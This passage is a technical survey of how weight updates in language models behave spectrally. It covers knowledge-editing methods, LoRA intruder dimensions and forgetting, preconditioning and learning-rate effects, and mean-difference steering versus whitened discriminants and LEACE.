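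Cao and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's read directions responded much less to other edits' keys than MEMIT's did on GPT-2 XL, but that AlphaEdit's performance still declined over long sequences of edits. Their method, DeltaEdit, keeps AlphaEdit's read directions and trains each new write vector to be perpendicular to earlier ones. It applies this constraint only when earlier edits respond unusually strongly to the new key, and it blocks at most three quarters of the output directions.

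After 3,000 single edits from CounterFact on LLaMA3-8B, the new answer was the model's top choice for 94 percent of edits with DeltaEdit and 77 percent with AlphaEdit. Locality by the same strict measure was 34 percent with DeltaEdit and 18 percent with AlphaEdit. On ZsRE, DeltaEdit's efficacy was less than half a point higher than AlphaEdit's. Cao and colleagues suggest that the answers in ZsRE are less similar to one another, so their write vectors interfere less to begin with.

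Zhang and colleagues compared DeltaEdit with REVIVE in the same setting, using the more lenient CounterFact scores that only compare the old and new answers.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 93.8 | 84.8 | 64.4 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 99.4 | 93.5 | 64.4 |
| DeltaEdit | 98.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 |

REVIVE did not improve locality here, while DeltaEdit raised it by 14 points. At this stage, damage to similar facts seems to come more from overlapping edits than from changes to the dominant directions of $W$. The edited matrix in LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 outputs, so at most 4,096 write directions can be mutually perpendicular, and DeltaEdit would have to reuse some of them in a much longer run.

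### Normalizing gradients over long runs

Editors that survive hundreds of thousands of edits control the write directions statistically. They start from the value gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the edited module's output. Gradients for different facts can have a large component in common, in which case unrelated edits push the output in similar directions. *More Edits, More Stable* uses the name lifelong normalization for the remedy, which is to keep a running mean and variance of the gradients over all edits so far and use them to standardize each new gradient. UltraEdit does this separately for each coordinate. StableEdit, the paper's own method, uses the full covariance $\Sigma$ and the mean $m$ to whiten each gradient $g$:

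$$\tilde g=\Sigma^{-1/2}(g-m).$$

Suppose the gradients have mean $(1,0)$ and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.01. The gradients $(1.1,\,0.01)$ and $(1.1,\,-0.01)$ have a cosine of 0.9998. Subtracting the mean lowers it only to 0.98, because both differ from the mean mostly along the first coordinate. Whitening turns them into $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are perpendicular.

StableEdit puts the whitened gradients, scaled and with their signs reversed, into the columns of $V$ and the keys of the current batch into the columns of $H$. The update is then the ridge regression solution

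$$\Delta W=VH^\top\left(HH^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

It does not use $C$. The whitening acts on the write directions, whereas the inverse of $C$ in ROME acts on the read direction.

**Early edits can help later ones.** With normalization, the second half of a sequence of edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct went better when the first half had already been applied than when editing started at the midpoint. The paper's explanation is that early edits improve the estimates of $m$ and $\Sigma$. More accurate estimates keep updates small and nearly perpendicular, so the distribution of gradients changes slowly and the estimates stay accurate. The proof assumes that this change slows down fast enough, and measured changes in the running estimates are consistent with that assumption.

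StableEdit uses this effect by warming up with 2,000 edits, or 20,000 for very long runs. To test whether the benefit came from the estimates or the changed weights, the researchers updated the estimates on 100 warm-up examples without editing the model. Scores differed from those with the full warm-up by only 0.52 points on average. Warming up on medical facts instead of facts from the test domain also made little difference.

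Removing normalization from StableEdit on Mistral-7B lowered efficacy on WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes in Wikidata, from 78.9 to 39.1 percent. This drop, which the researchers describe as a collapse, occurred because the edits had become too small to have any effect. The unedited model also scores 39.1 percent, and the two models' other scores match just as closely. The largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ was typically between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so whitening enlarges gradients by a factor of at least 100 to 1,000, and the researchers did not increase the step size to compensate for removing it. Cosines between successive updates are better evidence about direction because they do not depend on the size of the updates. On GPT-J, these cosines stayed near zero with normalization and moved far from zero without it.

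**How the condition number changes.** In runs of 500,000 edits, the condition number of $\Sigma$ fell substantially at first and then settled into a stable range. Any stream of gradients should produce part of this fall. The edited modules have about 4,096 outputs, so if each edit supplies one gradient, the data alone cannot give $\Sigma$ full rank until there have been more than 4,096 edits. Unseen directions keep only the tiny starting value StableEdit assigns them, which makes the condition number very large. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the condition number rose again for a while around 400,000 edits. StableEdit remained stable even though it inverts $\Sigma$, while UltraEdit, which doesn't invert it, got noticeably worse. A high condition number therefore does not predict failure in any simple way.

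The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 17,000 to 20,000 edits. FEVER asks whether a claim is true or false.

| Benchmark | Efficacy, UltraEdit | Efficacy, StableEdit | Locality, unedited | Locality, StableEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 90.1 | 90.6 | 38.9 | 48.2 |
| FEVER | 95.4 | 97.9 | 0.3 | 69.2 |
| WikiBigEdit | 79.6 | 81.2 | 38.9 | 45.2 |
| UltraEditBench | 85.7 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 69.1 |

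Locality, measured here as accuracy on unrelated questions, rises on every benchmark, including from almost zero to 69 percent on FEVER. The edits probably taught the model to answer in the expected format, which may be useful, but they also changed its responses to questions they should not have affected. Scores on five GLUE tasks stayed close to the unedited model's through 30,000 edits, which is better evidence that StableEdit avoids broad damage.

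### Small directions in the hidden states

Ren and colleagues instead find the largest relative disturbance in directions along which the model's hidden states hardly vary. They compare the change that an edit causes along each direction with the typical size of the hidden states there. If that size is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a change of 0.1 is a 0.1 percent disturbance in the first and a 1,000 percent disturbance in the second. After 1,000 MEMIT edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest relative changes at layer 30 were in the directions with the smallest singular values. Even a single edit often caused changes larger than the typical size in many directions.

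The paper attributes this to "dimensional collapse" of the hidden states and reports condition numbers above a million in every layer it lists. The collapse looks milder when measured by effective rank, which was between 76 and 80 percent of the full 4,096 dimensions at layers 5 to 25 and fell to 25 percent only at layer 31. The condition number at layer 5 was 57 million, which is beyond what 32-bit arithmetic can reliably resolve, so the smallest singular value there may be mostly rounding error.

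A large relative change in a direction may do little harm if later layers make little use of that direction. Zhang and colleagues found that noise written to the weakest output directions of $W$ did little harm, even though ordinary outputs there are probably small, which would make the relative change large. The two studies decompose different matrices, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but only Zhang and colleagues varied the direction of a change and measured the damage.

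Ren and colleagues also found that the weak directions turn quickly during sequential editing, while the dominant ones are more stable at first. This turning could happen without any loss of function, because singular vectors turn easily when their singular values are close. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a 2×2 diagonal matrix turns its singular vectors by 32 degrees if the diagonal entries are 1.01 and 1, but by only 0.06 degrees if they are 10 and 1.

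They correlated the median relative change with test scores over a sequence of edits. For efficacy, the rank correlation was −0.96 with MEMIT and −0.86 with ROME, but only −0.20 with AlphaEdit, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-values imply only nine measurements per editor. Strong correlations for MEMIT and ROME would be likely even if neither relative change nor damage caused the other, because both tend to increase with the number of edits.

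## Rank and concentration in LoRA updates

Repeated editing adds many small updates to a weight matrix, whereas a LoRA run adds a single larger one. The nominal rank $r$ of the LoRA update limits how many directions it has, but not how unevenly its norm is spread over them. For example, if a weight matrix has a largest singular value of 10 and the update has a Frobenius norm of 12, an update that lies entirely in one direction has a singular value of 12, which exceeds the largest in the original matrix. If the same norm is spread evenly over 144 directions, each singular value is 1.

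The largest singular value of a rank-$r$ update is at least the update's Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt r$, so a low rank forces some concentration. For example, a rank-16 update with a Frobenius norm of 12 has a largest singular value of at least 3. With full fine-tuning, the update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix could in principle have a largest singular value as small as 1/64 of its Frobenius norm.

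In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used an entropy formula to measure the effective rank of weight updates in RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. Updates from full fine-tuning had an effective rank above 400. The effective rank of LoRA updates depended strongly on $\alpha$, the constant in LoRA's scale factor $\gamma=\alpha/r$. At a nominal rank of $r=768$, it was above 100 with $\alpha=2r$ but below 100 with $\alpha=8$. Effective rank alone did not explain how differently the two methods affected the model, so the researchers examined individual singular vectors.

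### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten leading output-side singular vectors of a fine-tuned matrix and computed the cosine similarity of each with every singular vector of the original matrix. A vector is an intruder dimension if its highest cosine is below a cutoff such as 0.5. The original singular vectors span the whole space, but in high dimensions a vector can still be nearly perpendicular to all of them. The highest cosine can be as low as 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, whereas in two dimensions it is always at least 0.71.

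LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned with LoRA had intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on math had none, and fully fine-tuned models almost never had any. During LoRA training, the singular values of the intruder dimensions grew gradually, and their singular vectors moved up the ranking.

In RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, measured as the loss on text like the model's original training data. Both grow during training, so this correlation is weak evidence of a causal link. Shuttleworth and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the intruders directly. In each matrix that had one, they multiplied the top intruder's singular value by a factor between 0 and 1 and left the rest of the update unchanged. The table shows the results of halving it in LLaMA2-7B. Forgetting here is the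 rise in loss from fine-tuning, and both columns give relative changes.

| Fine-tuning data | Rank | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Math | 64 | −4.4% | −22.3% |
| Math | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |
| Code | 256 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

Shrinking the intruders restored part of the earlier behavior, with a small loss of performance in most cases, so they do contribute to forgetting. For comparison, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighboring singular vector that came from the original matrix, and forgetting increased in the RoBERTa models they tested. But shrinking that vector damages the original weights, which one would expect to increase forgetting. A better control would shrink the whole LoRA update slightly. If forgetting grows with the square of the update's size, as it does near a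 minimum of the original loss, making the update 13 percent smaller would already reduce forgetting by about 25 percent.

Forgetting has causes other than intruders. When LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same accuracy on a single task, full fine-tuning usually forgot more, although it had no intruders. LoRA forgot more at high learning rates and when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row. In the six-task sequence, each task added new intruders to the LoRA models, and they forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model, especially at low rank.

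Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to the cosine test because reordering a network's hidden units changes the cosines without changing what the network computes. Their alternative counts a direction as an intruder if it lies almost entirely outside the subspace that holds most of the original matrix's energy. Reordering matters little here, since fine-tuning starts from the original weights and keeps the units in the same order. Rescaling is a more serious problem, because applying the same rescaling to a gated feed-forward module in the original and fine-tuned models leaves both models' outputs unchanged but can change the number of intruders. The test also ignores the key covariance $C$, so it doesn't measure how strongly ordinary inputs activate an intruder.

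### The strength at which an intruder appears

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an update must be to produce an intruder. They start with a rank-one update $\theta uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. An exact equation gives the new singular values from the components of $u$ and $v$ along the singular vectors of $W$. If $u$ and $v$ point in random directions, these components are all about the same size, and only the singular values of $W$ matter. For a matrix with $p$ singular values and a ratio $c$ of its shorter side to its longer side, let

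$$D(z)=h(z)\left[1-c+c\,z^2h(z)\right],\quad\text{where}\quad h(z)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}.$$

A new singular value $z$ above the old ones must satisfy $D(z)=1/\theta^2$. Since $D$ falls as $z$ moves away from the spectrum, a solution beyond a point $z_0$ just above $\sigma_1$ exists only if $\theta$ is larger than

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D(z_0)}}.$$

A weaker update mixes into the existing singular vectors without producing a new leading one. For a LoRA update, $\theta$ is the largest singular value of $\gamma BA$. If we multiply the trained update by a strength $s$, the first intruder should appear at

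$$s^*=\frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)}.$$

The threshold $\bar\theta$ depends only on the original matrix, but $s^*$ also depends on the trained adapter. For a large square matrix of independent random entries with a largest singular value of 10, $\bar\theta$ is 5. It is closer to 10 if most singular values are much smaller than the largest, but it cannot exceed $z_0$, because each term in the sum for $h(z)$ is at least $1/z^2$. In the opening example, the update with all its norm in one direction is therefore past the threshold for any matrix whose largest singular value is 10. The evenly spread update would cross it only if $\bar\theta$ were below 1.

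The formula has no fitted parameters, but it requires a choice of $z_0$. If $z_0$ equaled $\sigma_1$, the threshold would be zero for every matrix. Xie and Alanwar varied $z_0$ from 0.01 to 3 percent above $\sigma_1$, and for most of their models the median threshold changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4. Their main test accepts errors of up to a factor of two, so the choice of $z_0$ can change the median threshold by about as much as the test tolerates.

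### Testing the threshold

Xie and Alanwar set their success criteria in their analysis code before running the test but did not register them publicly. They trained 18 adapters on seven base models, at ranks 16 and 256, and rescaled each update over 25 strengths to find where the first intruder appeared in each matrix. About two thirds of the 9,840 layer scans came from one model with many separate expert modules, so they averaged the results by adapter. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82 percent of layers, above the required 70 percent. The rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was 0.66, just above the required 0.6.

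Simpler predictions did about as well on these measures. Predicting the adapter's median measured threshold for every layer was accurate to within a factor of two for 83 percent of layers, although this requires measuring the thresholds first. Using the largest singular value of $W$ in place of $\bar\theta$ was that accurate for only 71 percent of layers, but its rank correlation was 0.72, higher than the full formula's. The formula was better at distinguishing layers with intruders from those without at the strength actually used. Given one layer of each kind, it ranked them correctly 89 percent of the time, whereas a constant prediction can do no better than chance.

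Real intruders appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. Most of this error disappeared when the prediction accounted for the adapter's actual directions and for several of them being strong at once. Another version of the prediction averaged two estimates of where the spectrum ends and was within a factor of two for 98 percent of layers. Xie and Alanwar chose to average these estimates after seeing the results on their own adapters, but the method also reached 99.7 percent on six adapters other people had trained.

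The threshold is also somewhat related to forgetting, measured here by the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median measured threshold. Perplexity usually reached that level after intruders had appeared in half of the layers, but a second batch of experiments contained exceptions. SmolLM2-1.7B reached it at half its median threshold and one Gemma-2-9B adapter at 0.28 times its median, so considerable forgetting can happen while most layers have no intruders.

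### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The participation ratio of the updates was about 385 on Qwen and 345 on Llama. In the median layer, the updates' strongest new direction, measured outside the dominant directions of the original matrix, had 0.5 percent of the strength needed to produce an intruder on Qwen and 0.8 percent on Llama. All 420 layers were below the threshold.

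Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to concentration, since LoRA puts comparable energy into at most $r$ directions. Concentration can explain only part of a gap this large. An update with a participation ratio of 385 has a largest singular value of at least 1/20 of its Frobenius norm. Putting the whole full fine-tuning update into one direction would therefore have strengthened that direction by at most a factor of about 20, to roughly 10 percent of the threshold on Qwen and 15 percent on Llama. Either the full updates were also smaller than the LoRA updates, or much of their energy lay in the dominant directions, which this measurement excludes.

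Full fine-tuning still causes forgetting, so some damage must come from elsewhere in the update. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, find it in the many weak directions. They fully fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each. They deleted every singular component of the update whose singular value fell below a cutoff from random matrix theory, which for a square matrix is about 2.9 times the median singular value. This recovered 81 percent of the accuracy lost on other benchmarks, and kept 97 percent of the accuracy on the trained task and 73 percent of the gains from fine-tuning on other benchmarks.

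Deleting components makes the update smaller, which could reduce forgetting regardless of which components are deleted. For comparison, Abro and Tahir also tested WiSE-FT, which moves all the weights partway back to their original values. It recovered nearly as much of the lost accuracy (76 percent) as deleting components did, but kept only 56 percent of the other gains. After full fine-tuning, the strong directions therefore seem to contain more of what is worth keeping. In LoRA updates, however, Shuttleworth and colleagues could often weaken the strongest new direction with little loss in accuracy. Whether a strong direction is useful or harmful thus depends partly on the training method that produced it.

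### Where the update lands and how strong it is

If the threshold matters for forgetting, strengthening an update in layers past the threshold should do more damage than adding the same norm in the other layers. Xie and Alanwar tested this on a rank-256 Mistral-7B adapter at twice its normal strength. Applying the update only in layers past the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while applying the same total Frobenius norm in the remaining layers raised it to 39.

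The experiment matched the two conditions on norm but not on number of modules. Of Mistral's 224 adapted matrices, 221 were past the threshold, which left three for the comparison. The first condition was therefore almost the whole adapter, and applying all of it at this strength gave a similar perplexity of 9,092. The second condition concentrated the same norm in three matrices and, as Xie and Alanwar point out, pushed some of them past their own thresholds. Perplexity also exaggerates the contrast because it is the exponential of the loss. The first condition increased the loss itself about 3.6 times as much as the second.

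The comparison on Qwen was more balanced, with 143 layers past the threshold and 53 below it at four times the normal strength. Perplexity rose by 4.20 for the layers past the threshold and by 2.69 for those below it, a ratio of 1.56, compared with about 1.5 on Llama. This suggests that layers past the threshold are somewhat more vulnerable, but the two groups may also differ in the kinds of matrices they contain and in how strongly ordinary inputs activate the update.

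Xie and Alanwar also built five kinds of artificial update for about 24 Qwen matrices, all with a Frobenius norm of $2\bar\theta$. A rank-one update therefore reaches the threshold exactly at a strength of 0.5.

| Energy of the update | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Random | Intruders in every matrix at a median strength of 0.50 |
| One direction | Dominant directions of $W$ | No intruders at any strength |
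| One direction | Weaker directions of $W$ | New leading singular value at about 0.50, but no intruder |
| Spread out | Dominant directions of $W$ | No intruders at any strength |
| 16 directions | Random | Intruders at about three times the strength |

For updates of equal norm, concentration and direction both determine whether an intruder forms. The results for aligned updates follow partly from the definition, since a vector that points along an original singular vector cannot be an intruder. Aligned updates can still be harmful. If a matrix's largest singular value is 10, adding 12 along the dominant direction raises that value to 22 and more than doubles the output for inputs along that direction, without producing an intruder. The experiment tested only for intruders, so it does not show which of the five updates causes the most forgetting.

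A more practical test caps the strength of each layer's update at 70 percent of its threshold, which requires measuring the update's usual size in an earlier run. On Mistral, where 91 percent of layers had intruders without the cap, it reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without hurting performance on the trained task. But a single scale for all layers, matched to the average strength under the cap, did equally well within the noise. The per-layer cap had a 16 percent advantage in perplexity and no clear advantage in accuracy.

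Halving the learning rate did even better on Mistral. Perplexity rose by only 1.12, accuracy on math problems was 68.8 percent, compared with 64.6 percent at the original rate, and the share of layers with intruders fell to 27 percent. On Qwen, where few layers had intruders to begin with, the cap changed almost nothing. Halving the learning rate there reduced the rise in perplexity, which was already small, from 0.35 to 0.14.

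These controls suggest that Mistral's forgetting came mostly from an update that was too strong overall, not from its strength in particular layers. The threshold may still be useful as a scale for judging when an update is too strong, since the same training recipe left intruders in no layer of a rank-256 OLMo-2 adapter and in nearly every layer of Mistral's. Controls that match only the Frobenius norm have a further weakness, because two matrices can have very different thresholds. The threshold may vary from head to head even for rank-one LoRA confined to single attention heads, where an update cannot spread over several directions.

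### A classical bound that rules nothing out

Xie and Alanwar also hoped to use Wedin's theorem, a standard result that limits how far singular vectors can turn when a matrix changes. To guarantee that the top $K$ singular directions stay roughly in place, they required the largest singular value of the update to be less than half the gap between the $K$th and the next singular value of $W$. They had planned to claim that rotation was controlled if at least 30 percent of layers met this condition, but none of the 9,840 layers did.

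The gaps between neighboring singular values in real matrices are often too small to meet the theorem's condition. If two neighboring values are 10 and 9.9, even an update of norm 0.06 fails it. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which the update acts exactly on those two directions. In a random rank-one update in 4,096 dimensions, the entry connecting a given input direction to a given output direction is only about 1/4,096 of the update's norm, so the update usually turns the singular vectors far less. An update can therefore fail the condition without turning the singular vectors much, and the theorem gives no useful information about these updates.

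### Conditioning of the training problem

The spectra of the two LoRA factors also affect how the update develops during training. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. Full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta G$. In LoRA, the gradient for $B$ is $\gamma GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $\gamma B^\top G$. Each factor thus scales the other's gradient. For a small step, the weights change by

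$$-\eta\gamma^2\left(GA^\top A+BB^\top G\right).$$

If $A$ has singular values 1 and 0.1, its condition number is 10, but learning through the first term is 100 times faster along one input direction than along the other. At the start of training, $B$ is zero, so only the first term contributes.

The same update can also train differently depending on how it is split between the factors. If we multiply $B$ by 10 and divide $A$ by 10, the product and the model's output stay the same, but the first term shrinks and the second grows, each by a factor of 100.

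This unequal learning may contribute to concentration, because directions that are strong in both factors grow faster. Multiplying the factors can also magnify differences between their singular values. If both factors have singular values 1 and 0.5 and their directions line up, the product has singular values 1 and 0.25. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving $A$ equal singular values, freezing it and training only $B$. The number of high-ranking intruder dimensions in RoBERTa dropped sharply, although freezing $A$ also limits what the update can learn.

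*Riemannian Preconditioned LoRA for Fine-Tuning Foundation Models* (2024) introduced a remedy that multiplies the gradient of $B$ by $(AA^\top)^{-1}$ and the gradient of $A$ by $(B^\top B)^{-1}$. The weights then change by

$$-\eta\gamma^2\left(GP_A+P_BG\right),$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ project onto the input directions of $A$ and the output directions of $B$. The singular values of the factors no longer matter, and neither does the way the product is split between them. In practice, a small ridge term keeps the inverses finite, which is necessary at the start because $B$ is zero.

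Takeda, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation*, point out that this formula double-counts the part of the gradient that lies in both subspaces. Their version subtracts $P_BGP_A$ once to correct this. For small steps, the resulting change is as close in direction to the full gradient as LoRA can get at that moment.

When they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to write restaurant descriptions, preconditioning helped more with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with AdamW, which already rescales each weight's gradient. They tuned the learning rate for each method. With SGD, BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, was 67.0 without preconditioning, 68.5 with the 2024 method and 69.4 with the new one. With AdamW, the scores were 70.2, 70.0 and 70.5. On LLaMA2-7B with AdamW, average accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 81.7 to 82.3 percent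 with the new method. The preconditioned AdamW runs used different averaging settings from the ordinary ones, so these small gains may not come entirely from preconditioning.

### Scaling and initialization

A variant called rsLoRA changes the scale of the update from $\alpha/r$ to $\alpha/\sqrt r$. With $\alpha=16$ and a rank of 64, the scale rises from 0.25 to 2. With $\alpha$ fixed, the usual scale can make high-rank adapters learn too slowly, which may be why Shuttleworth and colleagues found such low effective ranks with $\alpha=8$. But a larger scale can produce more intruders. In Xie and Alanwar's rank-64 adapters, rsLoRA raised the share of layers with intruders from 1 to 66 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 66 to 96 percent on Mistral-7B.

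PiSSA and MiLoRA change the directions from which training starts. PiSSA initializes the adapter with the top $r$ singular components of $W$, and MiLoRA uses the smallest $r$. Both subtract these components from the frozen matrix so that the model's initial output stays the same. The choice of components also changes the size of the training steps, so any improvement may not be due to the directions alone. PiSSA gives each factor the square root of each singular value. If the top singular value of $W$ is 10, a rank-one PiSSA adapter starts with $A^\top A$ and $BB^\top$ both equal to 10 along their directions. If the smallest singular value is 0.1, a rank-one MiLoRA adapter built the same way would start with both equal to 0.1. At the same learning rate, PiSSA's steps would then be 100 times as large for the same full gradient.

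In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) with respect to the adapter's weights at the start of training in Qwen3-0.6B. A larger eigenvalue means sharper curvature and usually requires a lower learning rate. The eigenvalue was about ten times as large for PiSSA as for ordinary LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about ten times lower. For MiLoRA, the eigenvalue was about twice as large and the best learning rate was 3.2 times lower.

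The effect on comparisons can be large. The next table shows their accuracy for Gemma-3-1B on math problems at rank 128 and batch size 64, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 19.6 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| Best of all rates tested | 20.5 | 20.7 | 20.0 |

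PiSSA scores 50 percent higher than LoRA at the lowest learning rate shown and 28 percent lower at the highest. When each method uses its best learning rate, the difference is within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues compared ten methods on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and found that the methods' best scores usually differed by no more than one or two percentage points. The choice of singular directions may still have a small effect that depends on rank. When Gemma was tested on math problems, PiSSA was up to 1.7 points worse than LoRA at low ranks and 0.3 points better at rank 256.

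*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, in more than 3,000 runs with 20 variants, that ordinary LoRA with suitable settings matched or outperformed most of them. Earlier papers often could not have found this because they reported results at a fixed learning rate, and a fixed value suits some initializations much better than others. This was the case for 46 of the 64 studies of LoRA variants that Lee and colleagues reviewed, which made the learning rate a hidden variable in the sense of this reference.

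Variants with equal accuracy on the trained task may still forget different amounts, and neither comparison of variants set out to measure forgetting. A fair test of forgetting would also have to control the learning rate. In Xie and Alanwar's rank-256 Mistral adapters, raising the learning rate from 0.000025 to 0.0008 increased the share of layers with intruders from 0 to 100 percent.

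## Activation covariance and steering vectors

Adding a steering vector changes the bias along one direction, so the vector has no spread of singular values that could make it ill-conditioned. But researchers compute the vector from activations and add it to activations, which vary far more along some directions than others. The covariance that matters here is mostly the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary around the average for texts that express a concept, and around the average for texts that don't.

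### How uneven variance contaminates a mean difference

The difference-of-means vector is $\Delta\mu=\mu_1-\mu_0$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two class averages. Suppose activations have two coordinates, both classes have a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and $\Delta\mu=(2,\,1)$. Four fifths of the vector's squared length lies along the first axis, but the classes differ by only 0.2 standard deviations on that axis and by 1 standard deviation on the second.

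The whitened discriminant, also known as Fisher's linear discriminant, corrects for the variance:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu=(0.02,\,1).$$

The direction $w$ lies almost entirely along the second axis, 62 degrees from $\Delta\mu$. No other direction separates the classes better. If both classes are Gaussian, a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it 76 percent of the time along $w$, but only 57 percent along $\Delta\mu$.

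The large first component of $\Delta\mu$ could be a real effect of the concept or sampling noise. With 50 texts per class, the standard error of the mean difference is 2 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second, so another sample could easily give $(0,\,1)$ or $(4,\,1)$. With 10,000 texts per class, the larger error would fall to 0.14, small enough to tell the two apart.

More data does not help if the classes differ in something besides the concept. Suppose the first coordinate depends on the topic, with sports texts at 10 and cooking texts at −10. If 60 percent of the texts with the concept are about sports, but only 50 percent of the texts without it are, the topic alone produces a mean difference of 2. If the two topics were at 1 and −1, the same imbalance would produce a difference of 0.2. The larger the variance along an axis, the more such an imbalance shifts the mean difference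 along it.

### Reading a concept and causing it

The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction that best produces it. In a 2014 paper on brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues explained why by distinguishing filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from measurements, and a pattern is how the signal appears in those measurements.

For example, let a concept $z$ be 1 or −1. The first coordinate of the activation is $z$ plus some noise, and the second coordinate is the same noise alone. The filter $(1,\,-1)$ recovers $z$ exactly because the noise cancels. The pattern is $(1,\,0)$, since changing $z$ changes only the first coordinate. Steering with the filter changes the second coordinate as much as the first, although the second does not depend on $z$.

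Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the activations gives its pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that the pattern of the whitened discriminant is a multiple of $\Delta\mu$. In the two-axis example, with equally many texts in each class, the covariance over both classes together turns the discriminant $(0.02,\,1)$ into $1.26$ times the mean difference $(2,\,1)$. The plain mean difference therefore describes how activations change with the concept and is not just a cruder version of the discriminant, which describes how to detect that change.

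Whether the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ or the whitened discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ steers better depends on the later layers and on what limits the strength. A small added vector $s$ changes the behavior by about $g\cdot s$, where $g$ is the gradient of the behavior with respect to the activation. Suppose the later layers use the whitened discriminant to detect the concept, so that $g=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. If the limit is on the length of $s$, the discriminant is the best choice, with more than twice the effect of $\Delta\mu$ in the example. If the limit is on how unusual the shift is relative to natural variation, measured by $s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s$, the best choice is $\Delta\mu$. Its advantage is only 2 percent in the example, but would be 40 percent for a mean difference of $(10,\,1)$. We therefore cannot assume that whitening improves steering, even when the later layers favor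 it.

Some methods steer with the discriminant. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses it to push a model's reasoning toward truthful steps. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that the mean difference is the shortest way across the boundary between two classes, but the proof assumes that the boundary is perpendicular to an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Under that assumption the discriminant points the same way as the mean difference, so the result doesn't help to choose between them when they differ.

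The disagreement also depends on coordinates. Cain treats whitening as one of many changes of coordinates that leave a network's function unchanged. In whitened coordinates, the probe's weights and the mean difference are both $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\mu$. In the original coordinates, the vector to add is $\Delta\mu$ and the probe's weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, because displacements and probes transform differently. The usual coordinates are not entirely arbitrary, since transformers normalize the activations that most steering methods change, which rules out most rescalings. But fitting a vector as a probe gives no particular reason to expect it to be a good displacement.

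### Metrics derived from a goal

Whitening is easier to justify when it follows from a stated objective, as it does in least-squares concept erasure (LEACE; Belrose et al., 2023). LEACE changes activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can detect a concept better than by guessing. For a concept that is either present or absent, this means making the two class averages equal.

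The task is to find a matrix that removes all of $\Delta\mu$ but has the smallest average squared effect on activations. This is the problem that ROME solves, with $\Delta\mu$ in place of both the key and the residual, so the solution has the same form. With $\mu$ as the overall mean, the new activation is

$$h'=h-\Delta\mu\,\frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\Delta\mu}.$$

LEACE thus uses the whitened discriminant to compute how far to move each activation, and moves it along the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. In the two-axis example, the mean squared change in activations is 6.1. An ordinary projection that removes everything along $\Delta\mu$ also makes the class averages equal, but its mean squared change is 81.

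The guarantee covers only linear probes. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on bird photographs and found that both LEACE and plain projection can leave information about the concept in the activation covariance, where a quadratic probe can recover it. This can happen when two classes have the same mean but different variances.

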